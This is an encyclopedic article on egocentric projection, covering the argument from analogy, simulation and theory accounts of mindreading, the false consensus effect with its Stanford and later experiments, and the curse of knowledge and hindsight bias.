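# Egocentric projection: errors from using one's own mind as the model of a different mind

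## Judging other minds by one's own

Egocentric projection is the use of one's own mind as a guide to somebody else's. A teacher does it when she guesses how much her pupils know from what she knows herself, and a voter does it when he guesses how his neighbours will vote from his own preference. It often works, but psychologists and philosophers have studied it largely through the mistakes it produces, which tend to be biased toward what the guesser thinks.

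Shannon Spaulding's *Mind Misreading* describes a philosopher who learns that a new acquaintance, Sally, is also a philosopher. In her experience, philosophers tend to have political views like her own, so she assumes Sally does too and gives it no more thought. Suppose Sally in fact votes for the other party. Sally is the *target*, the person, group, animal or machine whose mind someone is judging. The philosopher was using *projection*, which means treating her own beliefs as evidence about Sally's. People also do this with their knowledge, preferences and abilities. Projection is not a mistake in itself, and if Sally had shared her politics, the guess would have been quick and right. A *projection error* is the part of a mistake about a target that is in the direction of the judge's own answer.

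The words "the part of" matter because the philosopher based her guess on both her own opinions and what she had seen of other philosophers. Comparing her guess with that of a colleague who has the opposite politics but has met all the same people would separate the two influences. If they make the same wrong guess about Sally, the error came from their shared picture of philosophers, not from projection. If each guesses that Sally shares her own views, projection accounts for the difference between their guesses.

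### The argument from analogy

Philosophers first examined this kind of inference when asking whether other people have minds at all. A person feels her own pain, but her only evidence of anyone else's is their wincing and their words. John Stuart Mill's answer, published in 1865, is the standard example of the argument from analogy, which moves from known similarities between two things to a further similarity that nobody has observed. His argument runs roughly as follows.

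1. A person finds a regular sequence in her own case. Something happens to her body, she has a feeling, and she behaves in a certain way.
2. She knows that in her own case the first of these produces the last by way of the feeling.
3. Other people have bodies like hers, and when similar things happen to those bodies they behave much as she does. She can observe the beginning and the end of the sequence in them, though never the middle.
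4. Something must connect the beginning with the end in other people. Either it is a feeling, as it is in her, or it is something else and they are automatons.
5. Everything she can observe in them matches her own case, so she should suppose that the hidden part matches as well. Other people have feelings.

Mill likened the last step to Newton's reasoning about gravity. The force that brings down an apple was sufficient to hold the planets in their orbits, so Newton did not have to rule out every other force that might hold them there.

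Mill's reasoner draws a conclusion about all minds from a sample of one. Duncan Pritchard calls this reasoning defective because a correlation that holds in a single, apparently unrepresentative case cannot support a general conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* lists two further objections. One is that nobody could check the conclusion, even in principle. The other comes from Norman Malcolm, who followed Wittgenstein in rejecting the idea that people learn what thoughts and feelings are from their own case.

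Defenders have answered the single-case objection in several ways. A. J. Ayer denied that there is only one case, since each person has observed the link between feeling and behaviour many times. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson thought one case was enough if it establishes the link. Hyslop later warned against inferring like feelings from like behaviour, since the same behaviour might have different causes. He thought it safer to assume that like causes have like effects, so bodily states that cause pain in one person should cause it in another. Benham argues in *Analogies and Other Minds* that the objection misunderstands analogies, which can be well suited to inference from one instance, but grants that the argument from analogy has other problems.

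These replies answer Mill's question fairly well, but they are much less help to the philosopher who is wondering about Sally. Ayer's countless occasions all come from the philosopher's own life. She can learn from them that her embarrassment goes with blushing, but not whether she blushes more easily than most people. Hyslop's principle lets her infer like feelings only from like causes, and the causes of political opinions differ a good deal from one life to the next. So even if the single-case objection fails against the claim that Sally has opinions, it still applies in full to claims about what those opinions are.

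Robert Pargetter proposed an alternative to the argument from analogy that relies less on one's own case. He suggested that people may believe in other minds for the same reason that physicists believe in electrons, because nothing else explains the observations so well. On this view, a mind need not resemble one's own to be the best explanation of what an animal or a person does, which is an advantage when judging a strange mind. Andrew Melnyk objected that outward behaviour alone is too little evidence to support the belief, and that people must still draw on what they know from their own case.

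### Simulation and theory

A similar division runs through the later debate about how people actually "mindread", or attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others. On one account they do it by *simulation*: they imagine the other person's situation and run their own mental processes on it to predict what that person will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to foresee her opponent's move. She imagines having the opponent's position and aims, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. Because she is a chess player herself, she needs no general knowledge of how chess players think.

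The other account is *theory-based mindreading*, in which people predict a target from general beliefs about how minds, or minds of that kind, work. For example, they might believe that someone who wants a newspaper and thinks the corner shop sells it will go there, other things being equal. Few people could state the principles they use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) explains that supporters disagree about where these principles come from. Some place them in a specialised mental mechanism, which may be innate or develop through contact with other people. Others think that children build and revise them from evidence, much as scientists do.

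Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two methods to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can work it out from aerodynamics, or she can build a model of the plane and see what happens to it. Simulation is like the second approach, with the judge's own mind as the model.

People who simulate another mind with their own should make errors where the two minds differ. Suppose a voter finds candidate A the obvious choice and wants to predict an acquaintance's vote. If she simply imagines herself in the polling booth, she will predict A. To do better, she has to recall what the acquaintance has said or how he lives, and hold back her own preferences while she imagines being him. Simulation theorists call this "quarantine". It takes effort, and any preferences she fails to hold back will pull her prediction toward her own view. Some simulation theorists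 count the frequency of such errors as evidence for their account. Spaulding points out a second source of error, which is being wrong about oneself. Suppose a man thinks of himself as "colour-blind" about race but in fact holds racist attitudes, and he meets someone very like him. He rightly sees the resemblance, but because he is wrong about his own attitudes, he credits the other man with a belief in racial equality that neither of them has.

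If people read minds by using a theory, their mistakes should reflect the content of that theory. Someone with a false stereotype of farmers will misjudge farmers in the direction of the stereotype, whatever her own views. Using a theory involves no built-in bias toward the self. But a theory could include the belief that most people think as one does, and it would then produce the same errors as simulation. A bias toward the judge's own answer is therefore good evidence of projection but rather poor evidence about the mechanism behind it. Many mistakes also come from neither theory nor simulation. A tired or distracted judge falls back on the other person's age, race and gender, and a judge with something at stake interprets people in ways that suit her. Spaulding thinks neither account predicts these mistakes.

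Many philosophers now believe that people use both theory and simulation to understand other minds, and an old dispute helps show when each applies. Daniel Dennett asked what happens when someone pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind. She can only imagine what she already knows about bridges, so her "simulation" is really a theory, and Dennett thought the same must be true of pretending to be another person. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman agreed that a system radically unlike the simulator requires a theory, but replied that people are similar enough to run the process in their own minds and see the result. Heal added that simulation has limits even between people. If someone has taken an unfamiliar drug, imagining can't reveal its effects, and the judge needs information about the drug.

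Jackson then objected that the simulator must at least be assuming that people are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy. Salt dissolves because of its molecular structure and needs no knowledge of chemistry to do so. Likewise, simulation can work because people are alike, even if no one believes that they are. This seems right as a defence of simulation. But if simulation needs no belief about similarity, it will run just as smoothly on a target who is not similar, and the person using it will get no warning.

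### Humphrey's inner eye

The Cambridge psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thought that consciousness evolved because it helps animals judge others by themselves. In *Nature's Psychologists*, Humphrey (1980) considers an animal living in a complex social group. Its food, mates and safety depend on what its companions do next, so it needs to predict their behaviour. It could look for patterns in what happens to other animals and what they do afterwards, as a behaviourist would, but one lifetime does not provide enough data. An animal that can observe its own reasons has an advantage. It notices that going without food makes it hungry and that hunger makes it look for food, so when it sees a companion searching for food, it can infer that the companion is hungry.

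In a later magazine article, *Consciousness*, Humphrey (1982) described this ability as seeing "with an inner eye" into the mechanism that controls one's own behaviour. Neither paper's argument depends on the companion actually feeling anything. Humphrey remarks that a creature might do well to think of a magnet's north pole as *wanting* to approach a south pole, because it could correctly predict where the magnet would move despite being wrong about the magnet itself. On this account, natural selection rewards successful prediction.

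The proposal therefore depends heavily on how accurately people can predict others from themselves. If the inner eye evolved because it helps people foresee what others will do, it was useful only to the extent that one person's reasons resemble another's. Humphrey says the method works because the person looking inward is probably "not in reality untypical of human beings". But looking inward cannot show how typical that person is, or for which questions and targets.

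Humphrey knew that someone who has never had a feeling will be slow to recognise it in others. His 1980 paper suggests that play, dreams and even harsh treatment by parents serve to give the young a wide stock of feelings early on. Adults sometimes add to their stock deliberately. When Humphrey's young sister swallowed twenty plum stones, their mother swallowed thirty so that she could understand the symptoms. But some experiences are unavailable to any human. Zoologists had difficulty accepting that fish have an electric sense and birds a magnetic one, which Humphrey attributed to humans having no inner experience of either. A bat's sonar raises the same difficulty.

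The proposal remains speculative as an account of why consciousness exists, and Humphrey subtitled the 1982 article "a just-so story". The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran objected early on that it fits pain and hunger better than seeing red, since one can deal well with a person who reports colours correctly without knowing whether he experiences them. Humphrey admitted that he had not fully thought this through. According to Korn Ferry's *I've Been Told I'm Serving The Devil*, he later came to think that the main purpose of consciousness is more personal, though it keeps a social role. In New Philosopher's *Feature interview*, he nevertheless calls the idea that human minds exist to gain access to other human minds central to his philosophy. Whatever consciousness evolved to do, anyone who predicts others from herself relies on her own mind being typical.

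### Defensive projection, self-enhancement and empathy

Sigmund Freud used "projection" in a different and more famous sense, for a defence in which a person who cannot admit to a wish or trait of their own sees it in other people instead. The projection that psychologists study in judgments of other minds needs no such motive. It occurs even on trivial matters, such as whether most people like brown bread, and the judge usually admits to the view in question. Spaulding's man who thinks himself colour-blind, for example, credits the other man with the tolerant attitudes that he *believes* he has. If he were projecting in Freud's sense, he would disown his hostility and see it in the other man.

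Self-enhancement, the tendency to rate oneself above others, usually biases judgments in the opposite direction from projection. Suppose a woman scores 70 on a quiz on which the average is 60. If she guesses that the average was 65, she errs toward her own score, as one would expect from projection. If she guesses 50, she errs away from her score, which makes her look better by comparison. Both tendencies can affect the same person at once and may even cancel out, so a correct guess of 60 doesn't prove that she was free of either. Spaulding describes several related biases, including crediting one's successes to talent and one's failures to bad luck, and being convinced that people who disagree with oneself must be biased. These also distort judgments of other people, but they do so by treating oneself as different from them.

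Empathy is harder to separate, because philosophers sometimes use the word for simulation itself. In that sense it implies no kindness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes; a chess player puts herself in her opponent's place in order to beat her. In ordinary speech empathy includes sharing a person's feelings or caring about them, and a judge can project onto someone she does not care about. Robert Gordon distinguished imagining *oneself* in another person's situation from imagining being *that person* in it. The second requires the judge to set aside her own tastes and opinions, and if she manages it she projects very little. A judge who does only the first may mean well and still, in Shaun Gallagher's words, "understand only myself in that other's situation". A familiar result is a present that the giver, rather than the recipient, would have loved to receive.

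## The false consensus effect

In most research on projection, people make judgments about groups rather than individuals. For example, a student says whether she would wear a silly sign around campus and guesses what percentage of other students would. The *false consensus effect* is the finding that people who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. Researchers measure the effect by taking the average estimate among those who chose an option and subtracting the average among those who rejected it.

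The false consensus effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, so measuring it doesn't require the true percentage. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), which gave the effect its name, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked 80 students to imagine a class voting on whether to write term papers alone or in teams of three who would share a grade. Of these students, 80% preferred to work alone. On average, they guessed that 67.4% of their peers would also prefer to work alone, while the students who preferred teams guessed 45.9%. The difference of 21.5 points is a false consensus effect, even though the majority underestimated how popular its own view was. Both groups can also be wrong in the same direction. For example, abusive and non-abusive parents might both underestimate how common child abuse is, but there would still be a false consensus effect if the abusive parents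 gave the higher figure.

Many summaries nevertheless define the effect as overestimating how many people agree with oneself. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, uses this definition, as does the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), which adds that the effect is much stronger among people in a minority. Under this looser definition, that difference is largely arithmetic. If a question splits people 70 to 30 and everyone guesses that two-thirds of people agree with them, the majority underestimates its support by about 3 percentage points and the minority overestimates its own by about 37.

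### Four studies at Stanford

Ross and colleagues ran four studies with Stanford undergraduates. In the first, 320 students each read one of four stories that ended in a choice. One was the story about term papers. In another, a man asks a shopper whether she likes the supermarket, then tells her she was filmed and asks her to let the chain use her answer in a commercial. The other two concerned a speeding ticket with several details wrong, which the driver could pay or contest, and a referendum on reviving the space programme. Students estimated how their peers would choose before saying what they would do themselves. In all four stories, students who favoured an option gave higher estimates for it than students who favoured the other, by 17 percentage points on average.

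In a broader second study, eighty students described themselves on 35 items and estimated the percentage of "college students in general" who fitted each description. One item, about the removal of President Nixon, became unusable during the study. The effect appeared on 32 of the other 34, though only half of the 34 reached even a lenient standard of statistical significance. Students who preferred brown bread to white estimated that 52.5% of students did too, while those who preferred white estimated that 37.4% preferred brown. Political predictions produced some of the largest gaps. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade thought that 63.3% of students expected it too, while the rest thought that 34.6% did. Everyday activities such as playing tennis and watching television produced no significant differences.

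The last two studies used an odder request, to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that said "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". In the third, 104 students read about an experimenter making this request. In the fourth, an experimenter actually made it to 80 students who had come to the laboratory for a study of "communication techniques". They knew they would get course credit whether they accepted or refused. Each student marked their choice in private, then estimated how many others would accept.

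| Choice | Share who made it | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who did not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the supermarket release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Write the term paper alone | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
| Pay the speeding fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Vote against space spending | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (imagined) | 53% | 64.6% | 31.2% | 33.4 |
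| Wear "Repent" (imagined) | 51% | 58.3% | 29.7% | 28.6 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real) | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% | 17.5 |
| Wear "Repent" (real) | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40.2 |

Averaged over the two signs, the gap was 29 points when the request was real and 31 when it was imagined, so the effect is not just a product of hypothetical questions. The difference between the two signs in the real study is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, since there were only 40 students per sign.

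Ross and colleagues also expected people to read more into choices that differed from their own. Students who had actually been asked to wear the sign saw questionnaires supposedly filled in by two earlier participants, one who had agreed to wear it and one who had refused. The students rated both people on traits such as shyness and cooperativeness, and the researchers added up how far the ratings departed from "average" in either direction. Students who had refused inferred more about the wearer than about the refuser, with totals of 139.7 and 106.8. Among students who had agreed, the totals were nearly equal, at 120.1 for the wearer and 125.3 for the refuser.

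These judgments probably follow largely from the estimates. Someone who thinks few people would wear the sign will look for an explanation in the character of those who do. When Ross and colleagues controlled for each student's estimate, the student's own choice no longer had a significant effect on the trait ratings in either sandwich-board study. It still had a significant effect in two of the four stories.

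### Reviews and replications

In 1985 Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the false consensus effect from 23 studies in a meta-analysis. Zubrod and colleagues report that the effect was highly significant and moderate in size. It was larger when people answered few questions and when they estimated other people's choices before making their own.

The original effects were medium to large. A common measure of effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The test statistics that Ross and colleagues published imply a *d* of roughly 0.5 for the space programme, 0.8 for the speeding ticket, 1.0 for the supermarket and 1.1 for the term paper.

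The false consensus effect held up in *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), according to FORRT's *The "false consensus effect"*, an entry in a public atlas of replications. *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 were significant in the original direction, and the median *d* fell from 0.60 to 0.15. The false consensus effect also appears outside student samples. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira in which lobbyists, journalists and other unelected members of the political elite thought public opinion resembled their own.

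### One's own choice as evidence

There is little doubt that the gap exists, but whether it is a mistake is disputed. Ross and colleagues called the consensus "false", and two groups who give different figures for the same percentage cannot both be right. The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that both groups might still be reasonable.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give the example of a woman who enjoys Bergman's films and a fiancé who does not. She gives a higher estimate of the films' popularity than he does. If she had drawn a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents and he had drawn nothing, she could reasonably give a higher estimate of the proportion of blue chips. Her taste in films is also a sample of one from the population she is judging, so she would be wrong to ignore it.

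How much one draw should change her estimate depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose an urn holds 100 chips and she starts with a uniform prior, meaning that every mixture, from no blue chips to 100, is equally likely. Her best estimate of the share of blue chips is then 1/2. If she draws a blue chip, the all-red urn becomes impossible and the mostly blue urns become more likely. By Bayes's rule, the new probability of each mixture is its old probability times its share of blue chips, divided by 1/2. The urn with 80 blue chips goes from a probability of about 1% to about 1.6%. Averaging the share of blue chips over all the mixtures, weighted by their new probabilities, gives an estimate of about 2/3. If she had drawn a red chip, it would have been about 1/3. With a uniform prior, the estimate after *k* blue chips in *n* draws from a large population is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

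By the same reasoning, a student who would wear the sandwich board, and who knows nothing else about her peers, should estimate that 2/3 of them would wear it, while one who would refuse should estimate 1/3, so a gap of 33 points is justified. The gaps in the four stories were all smaller than that, and among the sandwich board requests only the real "Repent" one clearly exceeded it. By this standard, the Stanford students projected little more than was justified.

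But they did know other things about their peers. Suppose a student has learned the answers of *n* other people, *k* of whom said yes. Counting her own, she has *n* + 1 answers, and her estimate should be:

- (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3) if she would say yes herself;
- (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3) if she would say no.

The justified gap is the difference between these, 1/(*n* + 3). It falls from 33 points when she knows nobody else's answer to 17 when she knows three, and to about 4 when she knows twenty. The same fraction is the *projection weight* (*w*), which is how far her prediction should move toward her own answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (wholly). This assumes that she is as good a sample as anyone else. A judge who has reason to think she is more or less typical than other people should use a different weight.

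The original studies are therefore very hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much the students had already learned about one another. If that knowledge was as informative as three people's answers, the average gap of 17 points in the four stories was almost exactly right, but if it was as informative as twenty, the gap was about four times too large.

Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, extends Dawes's argument with a model in which everyone is rational. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and each person feels an inclination that matches the state with probability *p*, which is more than 1/2. Someone inclined toward option A should then expect another person to share the inclination with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.8, that probability is 68%, while someone inclined toward B should put the chance that another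 person favors A at 32%, so these unbiased people show a false consensus effect of 36 points. The same logic applies to beliefs about beliefs, since someone inclined toward A should also think it more likely than not that others expect her to choose A. Vanberg therefore warns economists who find that people's actions correlate with their expectations against concluding that the expectations caused the actions.

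### Tests for a truly false consensus

To find out whether people give themselves too much weight, a researcher has to control what they know about everybody else. Krueger and Clement did this in an experiment with 222 students, who read about the Stanford sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to take part. The students then had to suppose that they had met one participant who had agreed, then three, and finally twenty, all of whom had agreed. At the start, those who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would not. After twenty unanimous answers the two groups estimated 66.7% and 51.8%, and the gap was still 14.9 points. With a uniform prior the estimates should have been about 96% and 91%. (Krueger and Clement put the justified gap at 4.55 points instead of 4.3, because they count twenty answers in all.)

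The gap was more than three times too large, but both estimates were also much too low. The students made poor use of what they learned about others, which alone would keep the gap from closing. People are cautious about samples even when their own preferences are irrelevant. Krueger and Clement asked another 97 students about chips in an urn, and three-quarters of them still said 50% after drawing a blue one. After twenty blue chips, the average estimate was 83.6%, when it should have been about 95%. The students reading about sandwich boards may also have doubted that twenty people in a row would agree to something so embarrassing.

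A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison. Ninety-seven students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", learned the answer of one other person, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated how many people would agree. Students whose answer differed from the other person's had all seen one yes and one no, so their estimates should have matched. Instead, the estimate was 58.9% among those who had agreed with the statement and 47.2% among those who had disagreed. Over the whole experiment, a student's own answer shifted the estimate by 21 points and the other person's by less than 10. The students also expected the other person to show this bias, predicting that they would give a higher estimate if they had agreed with the statement.

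Krueger and Clement also tried to reduce the bias. They had 122 students respond to 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and estimate how many adults would agree with each. They warned some students about the bias, showed others the correct figure after every estimate, and did both for a third group. None of this reduced the bias. To isolate the unjustified part, they correlated each student's own answers with the errors in that student's estimates, and the average correlation was 0.16. Students tended to overestimate how many adults would agree with the statements they agreed with themselves.

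The same data also offer some support for projection. The students' estimates correlated only slightly with the true figures (0.07), and even this correlation vanished when Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. The students therefore owed any accuracy about which statements were more popular to consulting themselves. However, they could not tell how far to trust this method. Students with typical opinions should have projected more than students with unusual ones, but they did not. The difficulty with Humphrey's inner eye is that it does not show a person how typical she is.

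The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel call a consensus effect false only if people give their own choice more weight than that of a randomly chosen stranger from the group they are judging. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (2001), they had students in sessions of sixteen make simple choices, such as whether to take their payment immediately or a month later with 10% interest. In half of the rounds, the students saw what four randomly chosen participants had done before estimating the choices of the remaining eleven, and they earned money for accuracy. In these rounds, the students gave their own choice less weight than other people's. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that nobody could tell from the rounds without this information whether a bias was present.

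Engelmann and Strobel then brought the effect back in *The False Consensus Effect* (2004). They divided students into groups of four and gave each student 10 euros. Anyone could call for a lottery, which took 2 euros from every member of the group and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. The students then estimated how many of the twelve people in three other groups had called for a lottery, and earned 15 euros for a correct answer. All four members of a group had the same evidence, the group's four choices including their own, so those who had called for a lottery had no reason to give higher estimates than those who had not.

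Some groups were shown how many lotteries their members had called for. Nine of these groups included both students who had called for a lottery and students who had not, and in seven of the nine, those who had called for one gave the lower estimates. In other groups, each student saw only their own earnings, from which they could work out how many lotteries had been called for. For example, a student who had called for a lottery and finished with 16 euros could infer that two lotteries had taken place, so exactly one other member had called for one. In all ten mixed groups of this second type, the students who had called for a lottery gave the higher estimates, by an average of 3.7 people out of twelve.

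Most students in the second version seem not to have noticed that there was anything to work out. They spent less time on their estimates than students who saw the full report (59 seconds against 77), though they also had less to read. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the bias comes from how people process information, not from any special regard for themselves. Both versions offered the same money for accuracy, so payment cannot explain why the bias disappeared in only one. The full report did not make students more accurate. Six of the 48 who saw it gave exactly the right number, compared with ten of the 48 who did not, perhaps because those who saw it relied too heavily on the choices of three people.

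### What remains of the bias

People who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who do not. This gap is large and replicates well, but most published examples of it do not show that anyone reasoned badly. The evidence that part of the gap is unjustified comes from the few experiments that controlled what people knew, and their results conflict when participants could easily see other people's choices. Krueger and Clement's students still gave their own answer more weight than a stranger's, whereas Engelmann and Strobel's gave their own choice less weight than those of other members of their group. In Krueger and Clement's study, the strangers appeared only as lines on a screen and participants earned nothing for accuracy. That may explain the difference, but no experiment has settled it.

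The two teams' results agree better on a more modest point: people do not reduce their projection weight enough as evidence about others accumulates, unless the evidence is very easy to use. In the sandwich-board experiment, the weight fell from about 0.20 at the start to 0.15 after twenty answers. Weights of that size would suit someone who knew the answers of two to four other people. They are too high for most questions about colleagues or neighbours, whom a judge has observed for years. In ordinary life, her evidence also does not come in an easily used form, such as a list of what four randomly chosen neighbours did.

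Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, tested for the bias on traits that people have plenty of evidence about. They paid 154 students at the University of Warwick for accurate estimates about their fellow students, including their height and weight. Students at the extremes still overestimated how many others were like them. Tall students, for example, overestimated the number of tall students. This is evidence that the bias extends beyond questions of taste and opinion. Some of the effect may come from the method, however, because students were asked what percentage of their own sex were shorter than they were. A man taller than 97% of his peers can overestimate that figure by at most 3 percentage points but can underestimate it by up to 97, so careless guessing would produce part of the same pattern.

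### Competing explanations

Selective exposure can produce a false consensus effect without projection. People mostly spend time with others who share their background and interests, so a conservative and a socialist at the same university may have met different samples of students. If each generalises from friends, they will show the effect even if neither consults their own opinion. Proto and Sgroi describe the mistake as treating the views of similar friends as independent evidence. Zubrod and colleagues report an experiment by Luzsa and Mayr (2021) in which people who read news feeds that agreed with them came to overestimate public support for their views. Selective exposure must therefore explain some of the effect in politics. It explains much less of the sandwich board result, since few students can have watched their friends decide whether to wear one, and it does not explain the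 result for students who had each seen one yes and one no.

Ross and colleagues suggested that people also fill in the details of a situation differently. A student who imagines a charming interviewer outside the supermarket would sign the release and expects others to sign, while one who imagines a pushy interviewer would refuse and expects others to refuse. In effect, they are answering different questions. Thomas Gilovich tested this idea in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) and found larger effects on items that left more room for interpretation. This is a subtler kind of projection, in which the judge assumes that other people see the situation as she does. But differences in interpretation cannot be the whole explanation, because Engelmann and Strobel's lottery had exact rules and payoffs and still produced the effect. In a third version, they asked students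 to guess their partners' choices before seeing any results. Of the 23 students who had called for a lottery, 21 expected at least two of their three partners to have called for one, compared with only three of the nine who had not.

A third possibility is that people want to be in the majority because it makes their choices look sensible. If they were trying to justify choices they had already made, the effect should be larger when they choose first and estimate afterwards. Mullen and colleagues found no support for this prediction in their meta-analysis. Krueger and Clement controlled for how socially desirable each statement was, and the bias stayed the same. They also cite research in which threats to people's self-esteem made the effect stronger, so motives can add to the effect, but it seems to occur without them too.

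The remaining explanation is inference from oneself. Dawes's argument is sound as a standard for what a judge may conclude, but it describes people's actual behavior poorly. The same kind of student who ignores the first chip from an urn gives his own answer considerable weight, even after learning twenty other people's answers. Krueger and Clement suspect that people make this inference automatically, through a standing association between themselves and the norm rather than statistical reasoning. This would explain why warnings do not help and why unusual people project as much as typical ones, though Krueger and Clement acknowledge that it explains little about the mechanism. Such automatic inference also resembles simulation as its defenders describe it, which requires no belief about how similar the other person is.

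The first three explanations could all operate alongside this one, and no study has divided the effect among them. There is also some doubt about the direction of cause, since a student who expects everyone to wear the sign may agree to wear it so as not to stand out. In Krueger and Clement's sandwich-board experiment, 43% of students who answered after hearing about the twenty who agreed said they would have worn the sign, compared with 31% of those who answered before. The difference just missed statistical significance. Krueger and Clement treat it as tentative evidence against conformity, but that interpretation is too favorable to their own view. A study of kidney patients by McCauley and colleagues (1985), which they also cite, is better evidence. Patients whose transplants had succeeded gave a higher success rate for the operation than patients whose transplants had failed or who were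 still waiting for one, and a patient's opinion of the success rate could not have determined how the operation turned out.

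## The curse of knowledge

The *curse of knowledge* is the way that knowing something distorts a person's judgment of someone who doesn't know it. The person who knows usually assumes that the other shares some of that knowledge, or overestimates how easily the other will work it out. For example, someone who has finished a detective novel finds it hard to judge how soon a friend who is halfway through will suspect the butler.

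Dawes defended projection in the false consensus effect, which concerns choices and preferences, by arguing that one's own preference is fair evidence about other people's. That defence does not apply to the curse of knowledge. If a reader knows that her friend has not reached the last chapter of a murder mystery, her own ability to name the murderer is no evidence that he can. The correct projection weight for information the other person lacks is 0, so the curse of knowledge is much easier to identify as a mistake than the false consensus effect.

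*Hindsight bias* is the curse of knowledge applied to one's own earlier self. Someone who knows how an election turned out believes she had expected that result.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied both errors with the same materials. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave the probability of each of four outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, whether or not it had. In one sample, students who read only the account gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had been told it happened,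 by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

This result does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because people can learn from outcomes. In Fischhoff's example, a judge knows of four similar campaigns, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the judge then hears of another Gurkha victory, he may properly raise his estimate of their chances above 50%.

Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which the students had to set the outcome aside. In one, 80 students read an outcome and tried to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not known it. In the other, 94 students guessed what students at other universities, who had not learned the outcome, had estimated. Students who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than students who did not. The first error, hindsight bias, was about the same size as the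 second, the curse of knowledge. Fischhoff suspected that people who are asked about similar others answer as they think they would have answered themselves.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account of the campaign mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who were not told an outcome rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the British had won rated it at 5.78. Students who were told an outcome also thought that people who did not know it would have found the same facts important.

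FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the 1975 experiments and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked 890 people to answer as if they had not known the outcome. Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to find the effect and concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Other evidence for hindsight bias comes from real events rather than short stories. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

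### Traders who knew too much

Economists usually assume that a well-informed person can work out what a less informed person will think. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested this assumption and introduced the term "curse of knowledge", which Robin Hogarth had suggested.

They began by stating the assumption mathematically. Let I₀ be what the less informed person knows, and let I₁ include all of I₀ and something more. The best forecast of a quantity X from the smaller set is E(X | I₀). If the better-informed person wants to predict that forecast, her answer should be:

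E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

This is the law of iterated expectations. She has everything the other person is working from, so she can reproduce his forecast, and her additional information should not change the result. Camerer and colleagues proposed that people in fact end up somewhere between his forecast and their own:

estimate = *w* × E(X | I₁) + (1 − *w*) × E(X | I₀)

Suppose a man forecasts that a company will earn $3.00 a share, and a woman knows that it earned $4.00. If she guesses that he forecast $3.40, her guess is 40 cents too high, in the direction of what she knows. The gap between his forecast and the actual figure is one dollar, so the projection weight *w* is 0.4.

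In the experiment, 51 students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight real but little-known companies and predicted each one's earnings per share for 1980. They earned a dollar for every prediction within 10% of the actual figure. Two months later, two groups of nine different Wharton students received the same reports with the 1980 earnings filled in. They traded certificates that each paid a dividend equal to the original 51 students' average prediction. The actual earnings didn't affect a certificate's value, so a trader who let them influence her would pay too much or too little. The traders also estimated the original students' average prediction before, between and after two trading periods, and earned 25 cents for each estimate within 10% of it.

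Camerer and colleagues gave the same estimation task, without trading, to 32 business students at the University of Chicago, who also knew the 1980 earnings. Thirteen learned the correct answer after each company, but their estimates were no less biased than those of the other 19. In the trading sessions, prices settled between the first group's predictions and the actual earnings. After trading, the traders' own estimates were about half as biased as the Chicago students'.

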